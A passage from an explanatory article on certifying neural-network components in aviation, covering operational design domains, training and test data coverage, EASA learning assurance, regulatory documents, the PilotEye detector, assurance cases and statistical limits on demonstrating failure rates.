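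The procedure produces more detail than listing the network's inputs. Werner and colleagues compare their 16 rows for the turning network with the six numerical ranges that make up the ODD for a similar system from MLEAP, a European research project. The MLEAP list does not mention the type of aircraft, so the training data could include helicopters without breaking any rule. The DLR team's convention is to treat a condition missing from the operational domain as having no effect on the system, and the developers have to check that this is true. The team's table format cannot express a range that depends on another parameter, although EASA's definition calls for such dependencies.

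### Six parameters and 15,625 combinations

For the camera-based detector, converting the operational domain into what the network receives is harder, because an aircraft's size in the image depends on its wingspan as well as its distance. Suppose the domain includes other aircraft up to three kilometres away, and the camera spreads a 60-degree view over 4,000 pixels. Seen from the front at three kilometres, a light aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan is about 13 pixels wide, while an airliner with a 35-metre wingspan is about 45 pixels wide.

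Suppose the developers nevertheless settle on six parameters: altitude, range to the other aircraft, angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight, visibility, background and closing speed. They divide each into five bins. Range might go in steps of 600 metres, and background might be blue sky, white cloud, dark cloud, land or water. The number of combinations is

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5⁶ = 15,625.

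With 100 images for each combination, the developers need 1,562,500 images. Many would show rare conditions that a test aircraft might not encounter for months.

They could instead require only that every combination of values for any two parameters occurs somewhere in the data. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so the data must cover 15 × 25 = 375 combinations. Each image covers 15 of them at once, so fewer than 375 images can be enough.

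| What the images must cover | Cells | Fewest images that fill every cell once | Images for 100 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value of each parameter | 30 | 5 | 500 |
| Each pair of values | 375 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Each combination of all six | 15,625 | 15,625 | 1,562,500 |

A test set that covers every pair of values can miss failures that occur only when three or more particular values combine. For example, a distant aircraft may be easy to see in haze alone or sun glare alone, but disappear when the two combine. Of the 2,500 possible combinations of three values, the minimal set of 25 images contains only 500. Testers of ordinary software often cover only pairs because one or two conditions are enough to trigger most faults. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect this of a network that mixes thousands of pixels in every calculation.

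Some of the 15,625 combinations are unnecessary. An aircraft in the farthest range bin may be invisible in the thickest haze, and removing this pair of bins removes 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Closing speed hardly shows in a single image. If the network processes each image separately, the developers can test closing speed only in the whole system, which leaves 3,125 combinations for the network. Images without other aircraft have neither range nor closing speed, so tests for false alarms need a separate set of combinations of the other four parameters.

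Five bins may also be too few. In the nearest range bin, an aircraft looks six times as wide at 100 metres as it does at 600 metres, yet images at both distances count toward the same cell. Ten bins per parameter would give a million combinations, and 100 images of each would make 100 million images.

### Complete and representative data

A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD finely enough, and representative if conditions occur in it about as often as in actual use. EASA expects developers to check both properties in the training data, the data they use to tune the network, and the test data.

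For completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells, as above, and counting the data points in each. According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, the closest earlier attempt came from EASA and Collins Aerospace, who demonstrated the check on a simple grid of mission patterns and environments and judged the result by eye. The DLR researchers wanted an exact count. They chose VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, and divided its five inputs into bins: 100 for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds until closest approach and 9 for the previous advice. This gives

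100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells.

The researchers first fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, which left 192,000 cells. They then removed encounters that cannot end in a near collision, which they defined as a separation of under 100 feet. For example, with ten seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at most 533 feet, so it cannot come within 100 feet of an aircraft more than 633 feet above or below. The researchers also removed encounters in which the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 cells.

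The existing data came from earlier projects and had 1.97 million rows, but it covered only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.62%. Nobody had collected the data with coverage in mind, but the low figure still shows that a data set's size is a poor measure of its completeness. The method also lists the empty cells, which developers can fill with new simulations.

The reduction to 76,416 cells may leave out some safety-relevant combinations. Stefani and colleagues say that the step down from 192,000 cells preserves all of them, but the much larger step before it, from 55 million, relies on the assumption that the intruding aircraft flies level. A climbing intruder is also relevant to a collision, so full coverage of the remaining cells would be complete only for level intruders. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also debatable, since wrong advice could turn them back towards each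 other.

A cell also counts as covered if it contains a single data point, regardless of the network's output for that point. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

For representativeness, developers compare the data with the conditions expected in use. Suppose flight records show that the sun falls into the five angle bins in 10%, 15%, 30%, 25% and 20% of encounters. A set of 1,000 images should then contain about 100, 150, 300, 250 and 200 of them. If it actually contains 50, 200, 300, 250 and 200, the chi-square test, one of the methods that EASA lists, adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

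(50 − 100)² ÷ 100 + (200 − 150)² ÷ 150 = 25 + 16.7 = 41.7.

For five bins, chance alone would produce a value above about 9.5 only one time in 20, so the set does not match the records. A set could also pass the test for each parameter and still not match the records. For instance, all the images with a low sun might show water, even though the sun angles and the backgrounds each occur in the right proportions.

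The goals of completeness and representativeness can conflict. If a combination occurs in one in 100,000 encounters, a representative set needs ten million images to include 100 examples of it. Developers can stage such encounters or generate artificial images, but the set then contains far too many of them to be representative. They can correct for this by weighting the results by the real frequencies, if they know them. EASA considers the lack of reliable information about distributions a major difficulty in assessing completeness, and expects much of the assessment to rest on expert judgement.

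### Inside the ODD but unfamiliar

The most serious objection to this approach is that the parameters describe physical conditions rather than the pixels the network receives, so two images in the same cell can look very different. For example, a white glider and a dark helicopter can fly at the same altitude and range, in the same light and against the same cloud.

Kaakai and colleagues classify the data that a component can receive by its relation to the ODD, and one of their categories covers this problem. Their take-off example gives an instance of each category for the network.

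| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | The same outlier with its altitude recorded as 2,000 feet |
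| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

In the last row, the ODD lists speed and altitude but not air temperature. The network therefore gives the response that would suit Mach 0.225. The speed and altitude are both within their ranges, so they pass a check against the ODD.

Novelties are one source of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose the manufacturer of the detector collects all its images in summer and fills all 15,625 cells. In winter the aircraft flies over snow. The background is still "land" and the other five parameters are within their ranges, but the network has never processed an image of dark trees on white ground.

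Distribution shift can also happen when all the images are of familiar kinds. If the detector misses 2% of aircraft over land and 10% over water, and 5% of encounters take place over water, it misses 2.4% overall. If the operator then moves the aircraft to the coast and the share over water rises to 60%, the detector misses 6.8%. In both examples the test results no longer predict the detector's performance, because they do so only for new data from the same distribution as the test data.

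The manufacturer can refine the ODD by adding parameters such as snow cover, the type of aircraft, or the brightness, contrast and blur of the image. Werner and colleagues suggest tracing the signal's path to the sensor and noting everything that could affect it. Experts can then review the list, and experience in service will reveal further omissions. But each new parameter with five bins multiplies the number of combinations by five, so adding only the type of aircraft would raise it to 78,125, which would need 7.8 million images. The list will also never be finished, because EASA admits it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images".

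A manufacturer can also build in a margin above the required performance. If the detector must find 95% of aircraft and finds 98% in representative tests, it could fail completely on about 3% of encounters and still meet the requirement (0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.95). This margin helps with occasional unusual images, but much less when they come all at once, as on a winter flight over snow, and nobody can predict how many there will be.

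The remaining option is to detect unfamiliar inputs during operation, for example with a monitor that compares each image with the training data. Kaakai and colleagues warn that novelties may escape such monitoring, arguing that if developers could detect the missing feature, they would already have made it a parameter. This seems too pessimistic for images, since a monitor could flag a snowy landscape as unusual even if no one had thought of snow. Whether it would do so reliably enough depends on its design.

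These replies reduce the problem in different ways, and a manufacturer would probably need all of them. The ODD alone lets it show only that it has examined every combination on its list. Its case that the list includes everything important still depends on the experts who reviewed the list.

### How road-vehicle developers state an ODD

The car industry introduced the term ODD, but uses it for the automated driving system as a whole. Werner and colleagues point out that a carmaker's ODD therefore corresponds to aviation's operational domain. The standard ISO 34503 sorts ODD conditions into scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car itself). In the standard's table format, each row includes or excludes a condition. For example, the table for an automated motorway driving system might include divided motorways,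 speeds up to 95 km/h and light rain, and exclude snow and roadworks. DLR took the format of its tables from this standard.

Carmakers develop the ODD further through scenarios, such as another car cutting in from the right on a wet road. Scenarios suit a system-level ODD because drivers can understand them and because they test the cameras, the network and the brakes together. Some researchers also split the ODD into small pieces called micro-ODDs and tie validation tests to each. One micro-ODD might cover dry roads and another wet roads, where the car must allow for a longer braking distance.

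The entry "light rain" helps a driver decide whether to switch the system on, but it does not specify how many images of light rain the developers need, at what times of day, or how raindrops on the lens should look in them. Kaakai and colleagues wrote their data-centred definition to provide this kind of detail. They also argue that aviation cannot adopt the car industry's guidance unchanged, because aviation's regulators work differently, its assurance requirements are stricter, and any new method has to fit the existing standards for safety assessment and system development.

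## What do the new certification processes ask of a developer?

The ODD defines the conditions that the aircraft detector manufacturer's evidence must cover. The manufacturer also needs a development process that an authority will accept where low-level requirements, traceable code and structural coverage fail. EASA's answer is learning assurance, the planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, do about as well on new data as it did in development, and tolerate disturbed inputs.

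Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. In the first V, developers work down through requirements and data to training, then up to a verified trained model. In the second, they put the model on the aircraft's own processor and test the version that will fly.

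EASA will at first accept learned components only at levels less critical than A and B, because experience is limited and there are still no accepted methods for meeting the hardest objectives. The manufacturer also may not use the system's architecture to justify a lower level for a learned component, as designers of ordinary systems sometimes may. This rules out the version of the detector that steers the aircraft, so the steps below follow the version that warns the pilot, which is at level C.

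### Requirements for the images

The manufacturer first submits a plan for meeting each objective. It then writes requirements for the learned component. Many of these are familiar, such as what share of aircraft the detector must find, how quickly it must respond, and what it sends to the display. EASA also wants requirements for recognising inputs from outside the ODD and for recording data in service. The recordings let the manufacturer keep checking the detector's safety and help investigators reconstruct an accident.

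The largest addition is a set of requirements for the data. The manufacturer has to specify where images may come from, how accurate and sharp they must be, how people label them, how to protect the files from corruption, and how separate the training and testing images must be. For the detector, the manufacturer might require each labelled outline to lie within two pixels of the aircraft's edge. It might also require two people to label every image and a third to settle their disagreements. A reviewer can check a label against rules like these, but can't check a model's individual weights this way.

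Some requirements emerge only during development. For example, if the onboard processor is too slow to handle thirty images per second, the designers might settle for five. No higher-level requirement led to this choice, but it means that an aircraft closing at 120 metres per second comes 24 metres nearer between images instead of four. EASA asks for evidence that the designers reported every such decision to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment.

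### Three sets of data

Developers collect the images, label and clean them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose settings such as the number of units. They hold back the test set until they believe the network is finished.

Mistakes can occur at each step. EASA's examples include labelling errors, images from a single source, the use of a different camera in development than in service, and cleaning that removes supposed outliers. A technician who deletes every blurred image as faulty also deletes the only images showing what the camera records when the airframe vibrates. The manufacturer must therefore be able to trace every image back to its source and repeat each operation that changed it.

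For safety-related uses, EASA wants a test set that has no data point in common with the other two. Taken literally, this rule is too weak for video. Suppose a camera records ten frames per second and a program assigns 20% of all frames to the test set at random. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also test frames is only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

For the other 96% of test frames, the training and validation images include a nearly identical picture taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. The detector could then score well by memorizing particular aircraft. Developers can remove most of this problem by putting all frames from the same flight into one set.

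EASA prefers real images for the test set, with artificial ones as a supplement where appropriate. It makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing high-fidelity model, because that model can supply all the test data.

It is harder to check whether the sets are complete and representative, and EASA turned to Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year research project funded by the European Union, for methods. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the notice announcing the final report, lists the consortium members as Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. The consortium also studied generalisation and robustness.

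MLEAP's interim results, which EASA worked into its concept paper, include several tools for examining data. Principal component analysis compresses each image into two or three numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible. Developers plot these numbers, and an empty patch in the plot suggests missing data. An entropy-based method looks for regions so complex that the data set probably contains too few examples of them. Another method compares the test set with the training set sample by sample. None of these tools is conclusive, and the project led EASA to rely heavily on expert judgement. That reliance seems right for images, because snow and sunlit cloud may be plotted at the same point when a million pixels are reduced to two numbers. A plot with no empty patches is therefore weak evidence that the data are complete, though any empty patch is still worth investigating.

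### Training the network and testing it

Before training, the developers write down the network's structure, its settings, how they choose the starting weights, and the scores they will accept. They also record the loss function, the formula that measures errors during training, and explain how it relates to the performance they need. For example, a loss function that penalises a missed aircraft and a false alarm equally would suit the detector badly if misses are far more dangerous.

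The training software does not always have to meet aviation standards. A bug in it does no harm if later checks would expose the bad weights. EASA (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-based tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output unchecked. A manufacturer has to qualify its training environment if it wants certification credit for it, for example by arguing that the environment reliably produces good networks.

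EASA also asks for evidence that the training is reproducible. Developers can train the network several times on slightly different samples of the data and compare the results. If five runs all miss between 1.9% and 2.1% of aircraft, the data largely determine the outcome, but if the misses range from 0.8% to 5.0%, chance determines much of it. A wide range matters even though only one of the five networks will fly, because networks that differ this much on tested images probably differ on untested ones too. This suggests that the data do little to determine how the detector behaves on untested images.

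The developers then run the chosen network on the test set and pass the results to the safety engineers. They also have to show that the network's output stays steady under ordinary disturbances, such as camera noise, throughout the ODD. Further tests cover adverse conditions such as fog and snow, inputs from outside the ODD, and inputs designed to make the network fail.

The hardest objective at this stage is to quantify the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its development data and its expected error on new data from the same source. Statistical theory provides upper bounds, but EASA concedes that for large neural networks these are often too high to be useful unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, a developer can instead derive a bound from testing, which requires a large test set.

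If the network fails the test, the developers go back to an earlier step. Suppose the test shows that the network misses gliders, so the developers add images of gliders to the training data and retrain the network, which then passes the same test. The test set has now influenced the network, so the second result is not independent evidence. EASA warns that the developers may have to collect a new test set.

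### The same network on a smaller processor

All the test results so far come from the network on the ground. They apply to the converted version on the aircraft only if the conversion did not change the network's behaviour. Engineers can test ordinary software on its final processor and compare each output with a written requirement. For the detector, the most detailed description of the intended behaviour is the trained model, so the developers have to compare the onboard version with it.

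An invented example shows what can go wrong. The onboard processor stores each weight in eight bits, as a multiple of 0.01 between −1.27 and 1.27. A weight of 0.83 stays the same, but a weight of 0.004 becomes zero. A single weight that small hardly matters, but a network may use many of them together. Imagine a unit with 1,000 weights of 0.004 that responds to large, faint shapes, such as a white aircraft close by in bright haze. If the shape gives each input the value 0.5, the unit's sum is

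1,000 × 0.004 × 0.5 = 2,

well above a threshold of, say, 1. After rounding, the sum is 0, and the network can no longer detect such shapes at all.

Converting the network might hardly change its overall score. Suppose the trained network found 9,800 of 10,000 aircraft in the test, or 98%, including 50 large, faint ones. The converted network finds 9,750, or 97.5%. Both pass a requirement of 95%. But if the developers compare the two versions image by image, they find 50 disagreements, all over large, faint aircraft. This comparison needs no labels, so they can run it on every frame their test aircraft has recorded. A mathematical guarantee is harder. Rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005, so the sum of a unit with 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1 could change by as much as 50, which is far too wide a margin.

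EASA wants developers to document any rounding or removal of weights after training and to assess its effects while still working with the trained model. Ideally, the version they verify on the ground already has the rounded weights. Other discrepancies appear only when the parts are combined, so Bezzecchi and colleagues insist on checking the integrated system. For example, the training software might shrink each image from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels across by averaging blocks of four by four pixels, while the onboard software keeps every fourth row and column. Each program would meet its own specification, but a light aircraft three kilometres away is only about two pixels high in the original image, so the onboard software would miss it completely about half the time.

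The developers next repeat the performance tests on the aircraft's processor, using the same test set. They also run the usual software and hardware checks, such as whether an answer always arrives in time. If they later change the processor, the earlier approval does not carry over automatically, and they must analyse which evidence to produce again.

In the last step, someone who did not help prepare the data confirms that the developers used the right set at each stage and that the sets met their requirements. Because this check comes last, it covers the whole history of the data, including any images that moved from the test set into training during the repeated rounds of work.

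### Which of these documents are in force?

No authority has yet accepted a general standard for learned components the way EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C for ordinary software. The table shows the status of the main documents, based largely on EASA (2026) and *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for the committee writing the new standard.

| Document | Scope | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Systems that assist people or work with them under their supervision | Guidance since March 2024 |
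| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds more AI techniques and advanced automation | Proposal of June 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal of November 2025 |
| EASA's second proposal | The same framework, applied to each domain of aviation | Planned |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Components trained on labelled data and frozen before use, up to level C | Draft, due by the end of 2026 |
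| FAA roadmap | Principles for assuring the safety of AI | Strategy since 2024 |

EASA applies Issue 02 to individual projects through special conditions and certification review items, which the agency and an applicant use to settle questions that the existing rules leave open. According to EASA (2026), the newer issue adds techniques including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. EASA took comments on the newer issue until 12 August 2026.

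NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards formal rules. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

The reason for this rulemaking is the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Aircraft already have their own approval system, and the Act applies these requirements to them only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that EU lawmakers must take the requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. The detector's manufacturer would therefore meet them through EASA's rules,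 without a separate assessment under the Act. Because the requirements must be "taken into account", EASA also has some room to fit them to aviation. EASA intends its proposal for the domains that Article 108 covers and hopes to extend the framework to others later.

ED-324/ARP6983 is the industry's own standard, and its publication date keeps moving. SAE International's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. At that time SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026. But in June 2026 EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and the committee's page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The exact day is probably a placeholder, since the same page dates the committee's gap analysis to 31 December 2020, although it came out on 30 April 2021. The report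 of worked examples is not due until mid-2027. The draft also leaves out information security and human factors. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main worry is that the standard will come too late to support the agency's rules.

The FAA is proceeding in the opposite order, from single projects to general standards. Its roadmap contains principles but no detailed requirements. Under these principles, applicants should work within the existing safety system where possible, begin with less critical functions, and avoid describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design it. The FAA and the individual applicant record what they have agreed on novel questions in an issue paper. For its altitude adviser, Collins Aerospace gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its ODD, and the training data and process, along with the test results.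 This route is quicker than waiting for a standard, but a manufacturer that sells in both the US and Europe may have to do some of the work twice.

### PilotEye

PilotEye is a real product similar to the detector in the running example. It uses cameras to detect other aircraft, including gliders and drones that broadcast no position, and alerts the pilot. The avionics company Avidyne is developing it with Daedalean, which supplies the neural networks. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* reports that Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, the approval for a change to an existing aircraft design, with EASA validating it at the same time.

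The expected date has slipped several times. Daedalean (2022) planned to launch the product in 2023. In February 2024 the company was aiming for certification by the end of that year or early 2025, according to AIN's *Daedalean Building Blocks Toward AI Powered Autonomy* (2024). By June 2025 the expected date had moved to the end of 2025, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025).

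At that point, three and a half years after the application, the authorities had completed two of the four audits for a level C system. These audits normally cover, in order, the plans, the development, the verification and the finished product. The audit of the verification evidence, where a learned component differs most from ordinary software, had therefore probably not yet taken place.

AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that Destinus would acquire Daedalean and use its technology in unmanned aircraft. Vertical, a helicopter magazine, reported that the sale was expected to close by the end of 2025. According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* (June 2026), the head of EASA's AI programme said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. The note does not name PilotEye, and neither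 Avidyne nor Daedalean appears to have announced a certificate since.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay is due to the neural networks. New avionics are often late for ordinary reasons, and a change of owner can alter a company's priorities.

### Can a good process produce a bad detector?

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft of ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed component. A manufacturer could, for example, complete every step of the W and still end up with a detector that mistakes storm clouds for aircraft.

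The objection is stronger here than it would be against DO-178C, because a reviewer who traces code to requirements learns something about how the code behaves, but even a perfect training record does not explain the weights.

The FAA prefers that applicants set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them. For the detector, the manufacturer might have to specify how closely a marked position must match the true one, what share of aircraft the detector may miss on new images, and what level of statistical confidence is required. It would also specify how much a score may change when the brightness changes by one per cent, and what range of inputs the data must cover.

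In defence of the process, such measurements are only as good as the work that produced them. Imagine a team that trains 100 networks, each of which would find 95% of aircraft in the long run, and tries them all on the same 1,000 test images. Chance alone spreads the scores by about

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points,

so if the networks' errors are unrelated, the best of them will probably score between 96% and 97%. Another team trains a single network that really does find 96.5% and tests it once. Both teams submit about the same score for the same test. An authority could discover the difference by testing both networks on a large new set of images, but it seldom has one. Otherwise it depends on records of how each team used its test set, and the process exists to produce such records.

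SAE International and EUROCAE also describe their draft as performance-based, with performance requirements set at the system level. They call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This claims too much, because a detector that finds 98% of all aircraft can still miss every glider if gliders make up 2% of traffic.

The objection therefore holds against treating the process alone as proof, but not against requiring it before trusting the measurements. EASA does not rely on the process alone. It accepts that developers may be unable to examine a model's inner workings closely enough to meet every objective, and it asks them to address the remaining risk by other means.

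### Arguing from claims to evidence

An authority can ask the manufacturer for an assurance case instead of a list of completed activities. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. The manufacturer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, so a reviewer can challenge the reasoning at any point.

AMLAS, guidance from the University of York (2021), applies this method to learned components. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, much like the W, but at each stage developers must also explain in writing why their evidence supports the claim. UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a whole autonomous product, such as a driverless car. It lists the subjects the case must address but does not prescribe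 the design. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, the committee behind ED-324 drew on both documents, so the two approaches overlap.

The Overarching Properties, which the FAA mentioned in its research plan, reduce the argument to three claims. Intent means that the defined behaviour is the behaviour people actually need. Correctness means that the implementation follows the defined behaviour in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect. For the warning version of the detector, the argument might look like this, with invented figures:

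| Property | Claim | Evidence | A reviewer's likely question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Finding 95% of aircraft within three kilometres in daylight, with at most one false alarm per hour, makes collisions less likely | Hazard assessment, simulator trials with pilots | Do pilots look out less once they trust the tone? |
| Correctness | The installed detector achieves this throughout its ODD | 98% found on an independent test set, image-by-image comparison with the trained model | Does the ODD leave out something important, such as snow? |
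| Innocuity | Nothing else the network does can endanger the aircraft | The output reaches only a display and a loudspeaker, and the pilot can switch it off | Could a burst of false alarms distract the pilot just before landing? |

The claim about intent has little to do with machine learning. Two light aircraft three kilometres apart, flying head-on at 60 metres per second each, meet in 25 seconds. The manufacturer has to show that a pilot can hear the tone, find the other aircraft and turn away in that time, because otherwise even a flawless network would not help.

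Innocuity is harder to argue for a network than for ordinary code, because engineers cannot identify which weights are not needed to meet any requirement. The argument has to rest on where the output goes. This is plausible when the output is a tone and a symbol. In the steering version, a false detection turns the aircraft, so the claim fails unless something else in the system limits what the network can do.

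People who write an assurance case can also persuade themselves that the system is safe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some thirty years. A fixed list of objectives gives some protection against this, because applicants must meet each one even if they are already convinced the system is safe.

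## Can testing show that a learned component is safe enough?

In the sample assurance case, the main evidence that the detector works correctly is a test in which it found 98% of aircraft. The safety assessment instead sets limits in failures per flight hour, some of them extremely small. Whether tests can show that a component stays within such a limit depends mainly on how small the limit is.

### Hours without a failure

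Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures per hour, and testers run it for n hours in realistic conditions. If the hours are independent of one another, the probability of seeing no failure at all is about

e^(−λn).

Testers who see no failure cannot conclude that λ is zero, but they can rule out rates that would have made such a clean run unlikely. By convention they draw the line at a probability of 5%:

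e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n hours without a failure. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above this bound would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the system is good enough.

For a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which applies to major failure conditions, testers need 300,000 hours. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 500 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in three years. For the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers need 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years of one aircraft flying day and night. A single failure during the test raises either requirement by more than half.

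Ricky Butler and George Finelli described this obstacle for software in general in 1993, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in a separate paper that year. Aviation authorities get around it for ordinary software by also accepting records of how engineers wrote and checked the code. Such records provide less information about a learned component, so, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), evidence from operation becomes more important just where it is hardest to collect.

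Flight hours are also a poor measure of how thoroughly the aircraft detector has been tested, because an hour in an empty sky tests only for false alarms. If the aircraft comes within three kilometres of another once every ten hours (an invented figure), 300,000 hours contain 30,000 encounters. If the detector misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3 ÷ 30,000, or one in 10,000 encounters. But testers learn of a miss only if something else recorded the other aircraft. This is easy for the many aircraft that broadcast their positions. Gliders and small drones often do not, and a camera is most useful for detecting them.

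### How a fixed network can have a failure probability

Aviation gives software no failure probability, and a frozen network always produces the same output for the same image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains why a probability still makes sense for a learned component. The chance comes from the inputs. Some images make the network err, and each of them turns up in service with a certain frequency. The sum of those frequencies is the probability that the next image will produce an error. (An attacker who chooses the images is outside this calculation.)

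In principle the same reasoning applies to the spoiler software, but its errors, if it has any, are too rare to count, while a network that misses 2% of aircraft makes many. Pai expects regulators to require such figures for learned components, alongside the usual assurance levels.

### What 10,000 test images establish

Testers can estimate this probability from a sample of images. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the estimate is likely to be off. For n independent images and any margin ε,

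P(true error rate − measured error rate > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives

ε = √(ln 20 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.012.

If the detector misses 2% of the aircraft in 10,000 independent test images, its miss rate on new images from the same source is below 3.2% with 95% confidence. If it missed only 0.5% in training, the generalisation gap is at most 2.7 percentage points at the same confidence.

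The inequality is crude because it holds for any network and any mix of images. Taking into account that misses are rare lowers the limit from 3.2% to about 2.25%. Neither method gives a limit close to the rates in a safety assessment, because halving Hoeffding's margin takes four times as many images, and a margin of 10⁻⁵ would take 15 billion.

The formula also assumes that the developers did not use the test images to choose the network. If they pick the best of 100 networks on the same images, the permitted 5% has to be divided among all 100, so ln 20 becomes ln 2,000 and the margin grows from 1.2 to 1.9 points.

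Training selects from far more than 100 networks. A network with a million eight-bit weights has 256^1,000,000 possible settings. For 10,000 training images, the same calculation then gives a margin of about 1,670 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The developers would need more than 18 billion training images to reduce the margin to 1.2 points. Theorists have found tighter bounds, but this example shows why EASA accepts a bound from separate test images instead.

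### Seventeen minutes of video

A camera taking ten images a second records 10,000 in under 17 minutes. Suppose those images show 100 encounters, with 100 images each. Within an encounter, the aircraft, the light and the background hardly change, so a network that misses the aircraft in one image will probably miss it in the next. The testers can treat the average miss rate of each encounter as one independent measurement, which gives n = 100 and a margin of 12 points instead of 1.2. If all 100 encounters took place on the same afternoon, they are not independent either, and 12 points is too small a margin.

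Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Sometimes an accidental combination of pixels causes an error, and a tiny change in the next frame removes it. At other times the whole scene is of a kind that is intrinsically hard or barely covered by the training data, and the errors continue as long as the scene lasts. Testers can find out which kind dominates by counting how often one error follows another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes in its statistical model the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another, so that an assessor who is unsure whether tests are independent can account for that doubt.

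### From a miss rate to a safety requirement

EASA's concept paper outlines how to turn a network's error rate into a figure that the safety assessment can use. The developers list the ways the component can fail, choose a metric for each, and work out the probability of failure from the measured value. They add a margin for the generalisation gap, as in the increase from 2% to 3.2% above. If the margin is too large for the component to meet the safety objective, they have to constrain the training more tightly or change the system.

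Next they calculate how the ordinary software that processes the network's output alters the result, since it may combine several images before raising an alert. They also look for regions of the ODD where errors cluster and add limits or other protection there. They write the safety requirements only after these steps. EASA warns that the error rates in these calculations are averages, and says that linking machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis needs further research.

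Pai works through a similar chain for one aircraft system. While the aircraft taxis, a network detects "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera so that the system can warn the crew. The safety assessment classes a malfunction of the alert as minor because the crew is supposed to see the signs anyway.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Limit for a malfunction of the alert | 10⁻³ per flight hour |
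| Share allotted to missed signs, after adjustment for flight length and signs per flight | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation |
| Highest miss rate per image that meets this share | 12.4% |
| Highest miss rate allowed in the test | 10% |
| Independent images needed to check it | 26,393 |

A network that misses one image in ten can meet a limit of one sign in 5,000 because the system takes 12 images of each sign and needs only six detections to confirm it. It fails if seven or more images are misses. If misses are independent, the probability of this is

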